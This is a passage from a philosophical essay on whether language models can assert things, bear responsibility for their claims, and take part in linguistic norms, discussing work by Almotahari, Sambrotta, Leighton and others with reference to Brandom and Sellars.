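If a punishment has to hurt, no such change would help. Only something that could feel would be able to use concepts, so sapience would depend on sentience. But many sanctions work without hurting anyone. If a colleague's reports are often wrong, we stop taking her word and ask for evidence. A team can likewise reject an agent's reports that a program works unless it attaches the test results. The agent may respond by checking its work more carefully, whether or not it feels anything. A person can also make a false claim when nobody could punish him for it, as when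 a dying man wrongly tells his nurse that it is raining.

Responsibility matters to hearers as well. If Bob says that the bridge is closed because Ann told him so, anyone who doubts it can challenge Ann. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) argues that if machines can't be responsible for what they do, this affects when we can treat their outputs as reasons for belief. If Bob had heard about the bridge from a chatbot, he could ask it to justify the claim and get a fluent reply, but he might have to vouch for the chatbot himself, as he would for a thermometer.

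Responsibility for justifying a claim is different from liability for the harm it causes, though the two are easily confused. If a six-year-old says that the gate is shut, we may ask her how she knows. If the gate was open and the dog has bitten the postman, her parents will have to deal with the consequences. A machine might likewise have to justify its claims in conversation while a person or company remained liable for any damage.

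### Whether a model can assert anything

When an airport employee announces over a loudspeaker that a flight is boarding, everyone agrees that she has asserted it. Some philosophers ask why the same announcement shouldn't be an assertion when a computer makes it, since passengers learn the same thing from it in apparently the same way. They could even grant that the computer has no beliefs or intentions and call its announcement a "quasi-assertion", but still hold that the difference doesn't matter to the passengers.

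Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks that it does matter. The argument goes as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect for the person she is talking to.
2. Present language models can't have discursive respect.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. To assert something, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful human assertions do.
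5. Only something that can be a cooperative speaker is able to do that.
6. So present language models can't assert anything.

Discursive respect is a disposition to give proper weight to what one's partner wants from the conversation when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. It doesn't require admiration. Almotahari takes the underlying idea from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who gives the example of a boxer who respects his opponent's left hook. But when two people depend on each other's cooperation, each owes the other respect, and anyone who takes it without giving it is "mooching". So if language models had discursive respect for us, we would owe them respect too. Almotahari holds that we don't owe them respect, and concludes that they have no discursive respect for us.

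The definition seems to describe a functional role. A model that asks which Springfield the user means before it gives directions seems to be taking account of what the user wants. A functionalist could therefore reverse the argument and say that, because models have the disposition, we do owe them something in return, such as an answer about Springfield. But a user who closes the window instead of answering doesn't seem to have wronged anybody. Perhaps we owe something to those who have the disposition only if they also have something at stake in the conversation. In that case, models could have the disposition even though we owe them nothing, and step 2 loses its support.

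The argument requires only that a speaker be able to cooperate. A railway clerk who cares nothing for travellers can still tell them the right platform, and the argument allows for him because he could presumably cooperate if he tried. The argument also concerns only present models, so it wouldn't apply to a machine to which we did owe respect.

Sambrotta considers several other ways to classify what models produce. The company that runs a chatbot might be speaking through it, as a government speaks through a spokesman. He replies that in ordinary use no identifiable person or body stands behind each sentence, though this seems less true of an airline's chatbot that quotes a fare the airline has to honour. Another suggestion is that models make "proto-assertions", like children learning to talk. Sambrotta rejects this too, because he thinks such children partly grasp the norms of inference,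 whereas models respond to different norms. He prefers to say that models simulate assertion, and calls the results "degenerate speech acts". Users go along with the simulation much as they would with a game of make-believe.

If models can learn to track what follows from what, as some of the tests suggest, the comparison with children is better than Sambrotta allows. The comparison also fits Brandom's view that understanding comes in degrees. But a child's early claims count for something partly because adults expect her to grow into a speaker who answers for what she says, and people don't yet have a settled expectation like that about machines.

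### Seeing and acting

A model that handles only text can make just one of the three kinds of move that Sellars found in language, the move from words to other words. It can't look outside and report that it is raining, or go and bring in the washing. This was a serious objection to early chatbots, but it is weaker against machines that accept pictures and use tools. An agent can run a program, find that it crashes, infer that a file is missing and create the file. A robot with a camera could see the rain, infer that the washing will get wet and bring it in.

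It is uncertain how much of this a speaker needs. A woman blind from birth can say that the traffic light is red because her companion has told her, and she can draw the same conclusions from it as anyone else. But she can touch and hear the world, while a model trained only on text depends on people's reports for everything. Philosophers who explain meaning by causal connections would have to decide whether a word can still be connected to things by such an indirect route. Leighton points out in *Do LLMs Speak?* that they would need to explain how the connection passes from people who perceive things to their texts, and from the texts to a network's statistics.

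Fenoglio doubts that better senses or a richer internal picture of the world would help, because the designers would still decide what counted as relevant to the machine's task. This objection would apply to any artefact whose makers set its task, so it may prove too much. A surveyor takes her task and her standards of accuracy from other people, but her measurement of a field is still her own claim. Similarly, if chemists had built the synthetic woman cell by cell to measure fields, that purpose alone would not prevent her from asserting anything.

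Better contact with the world also wouldn't by itself teach a model to withdraw one of two conflicting statements. Poibeau argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model may refer to something successfully and still produce false or unstable statements about it. An agent with a perfect view of the bridge might report that it was closed, and a moment later that it was open, without treating the two reports as a conflict.

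### How much depends on the theory

Leighton thinks philosophers often agree about what models do but still reach opposite verdicts. If we follow Grice, speakers must intend their hearers to recognise their intentions, and models don't meet this condition. They also fail if meaning requires a function supplied by natural selection. Leighton objects to making such conditions a test for taking part in language at all, because many people would fail them too. A two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want" probably doesn't intend her mother to recognise her intentions. Adults who say "How's it going?" often aren't trying to make anyone believe anything. The words of a marriage ceremony get much of their meaning from the institution, not from the speaker's private thoughts.

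Leighton recommends asking in what senses a model takes part in language and why we want to know. To explain how people use a model to plan a trip, it may be enough to say that the model responds to norms. It gives Paris as the capital of France, rules out Lyon, and adjusts its answers when someone corrects it. To own a norm, a speaker must also treat what she says as a commitment for which others can hold her accountable. Leighton concludes that language models respond to norms but don't own them.

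That distinction is useful, but Brandom couldn't treat owning commitments as optional. In his theory, commitments explain what it is for one claim to follow from another, so a system that owned none wouldn't be making inferences, however well it responded to correction. Adopting his theory doesn't settle whether language models make commitments. Marchettoni and Fenoglio both draw on it and disagree, mainly because one asks whether a system can give and ask for reasons and the other asks whether it counts as a participant in that practice.

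The distinction also affects how a machine could use the word "believes". A scorekeeper who says "Ann believes of the library that it is on fire" takes responsibility for the words "the library". A machine that merely responded to norms might produce this report on all the right occasions. But if it had no commitments of its own, it wouldn't be responsible for picking out the library. Whoever repeated the report or acted on it would be.
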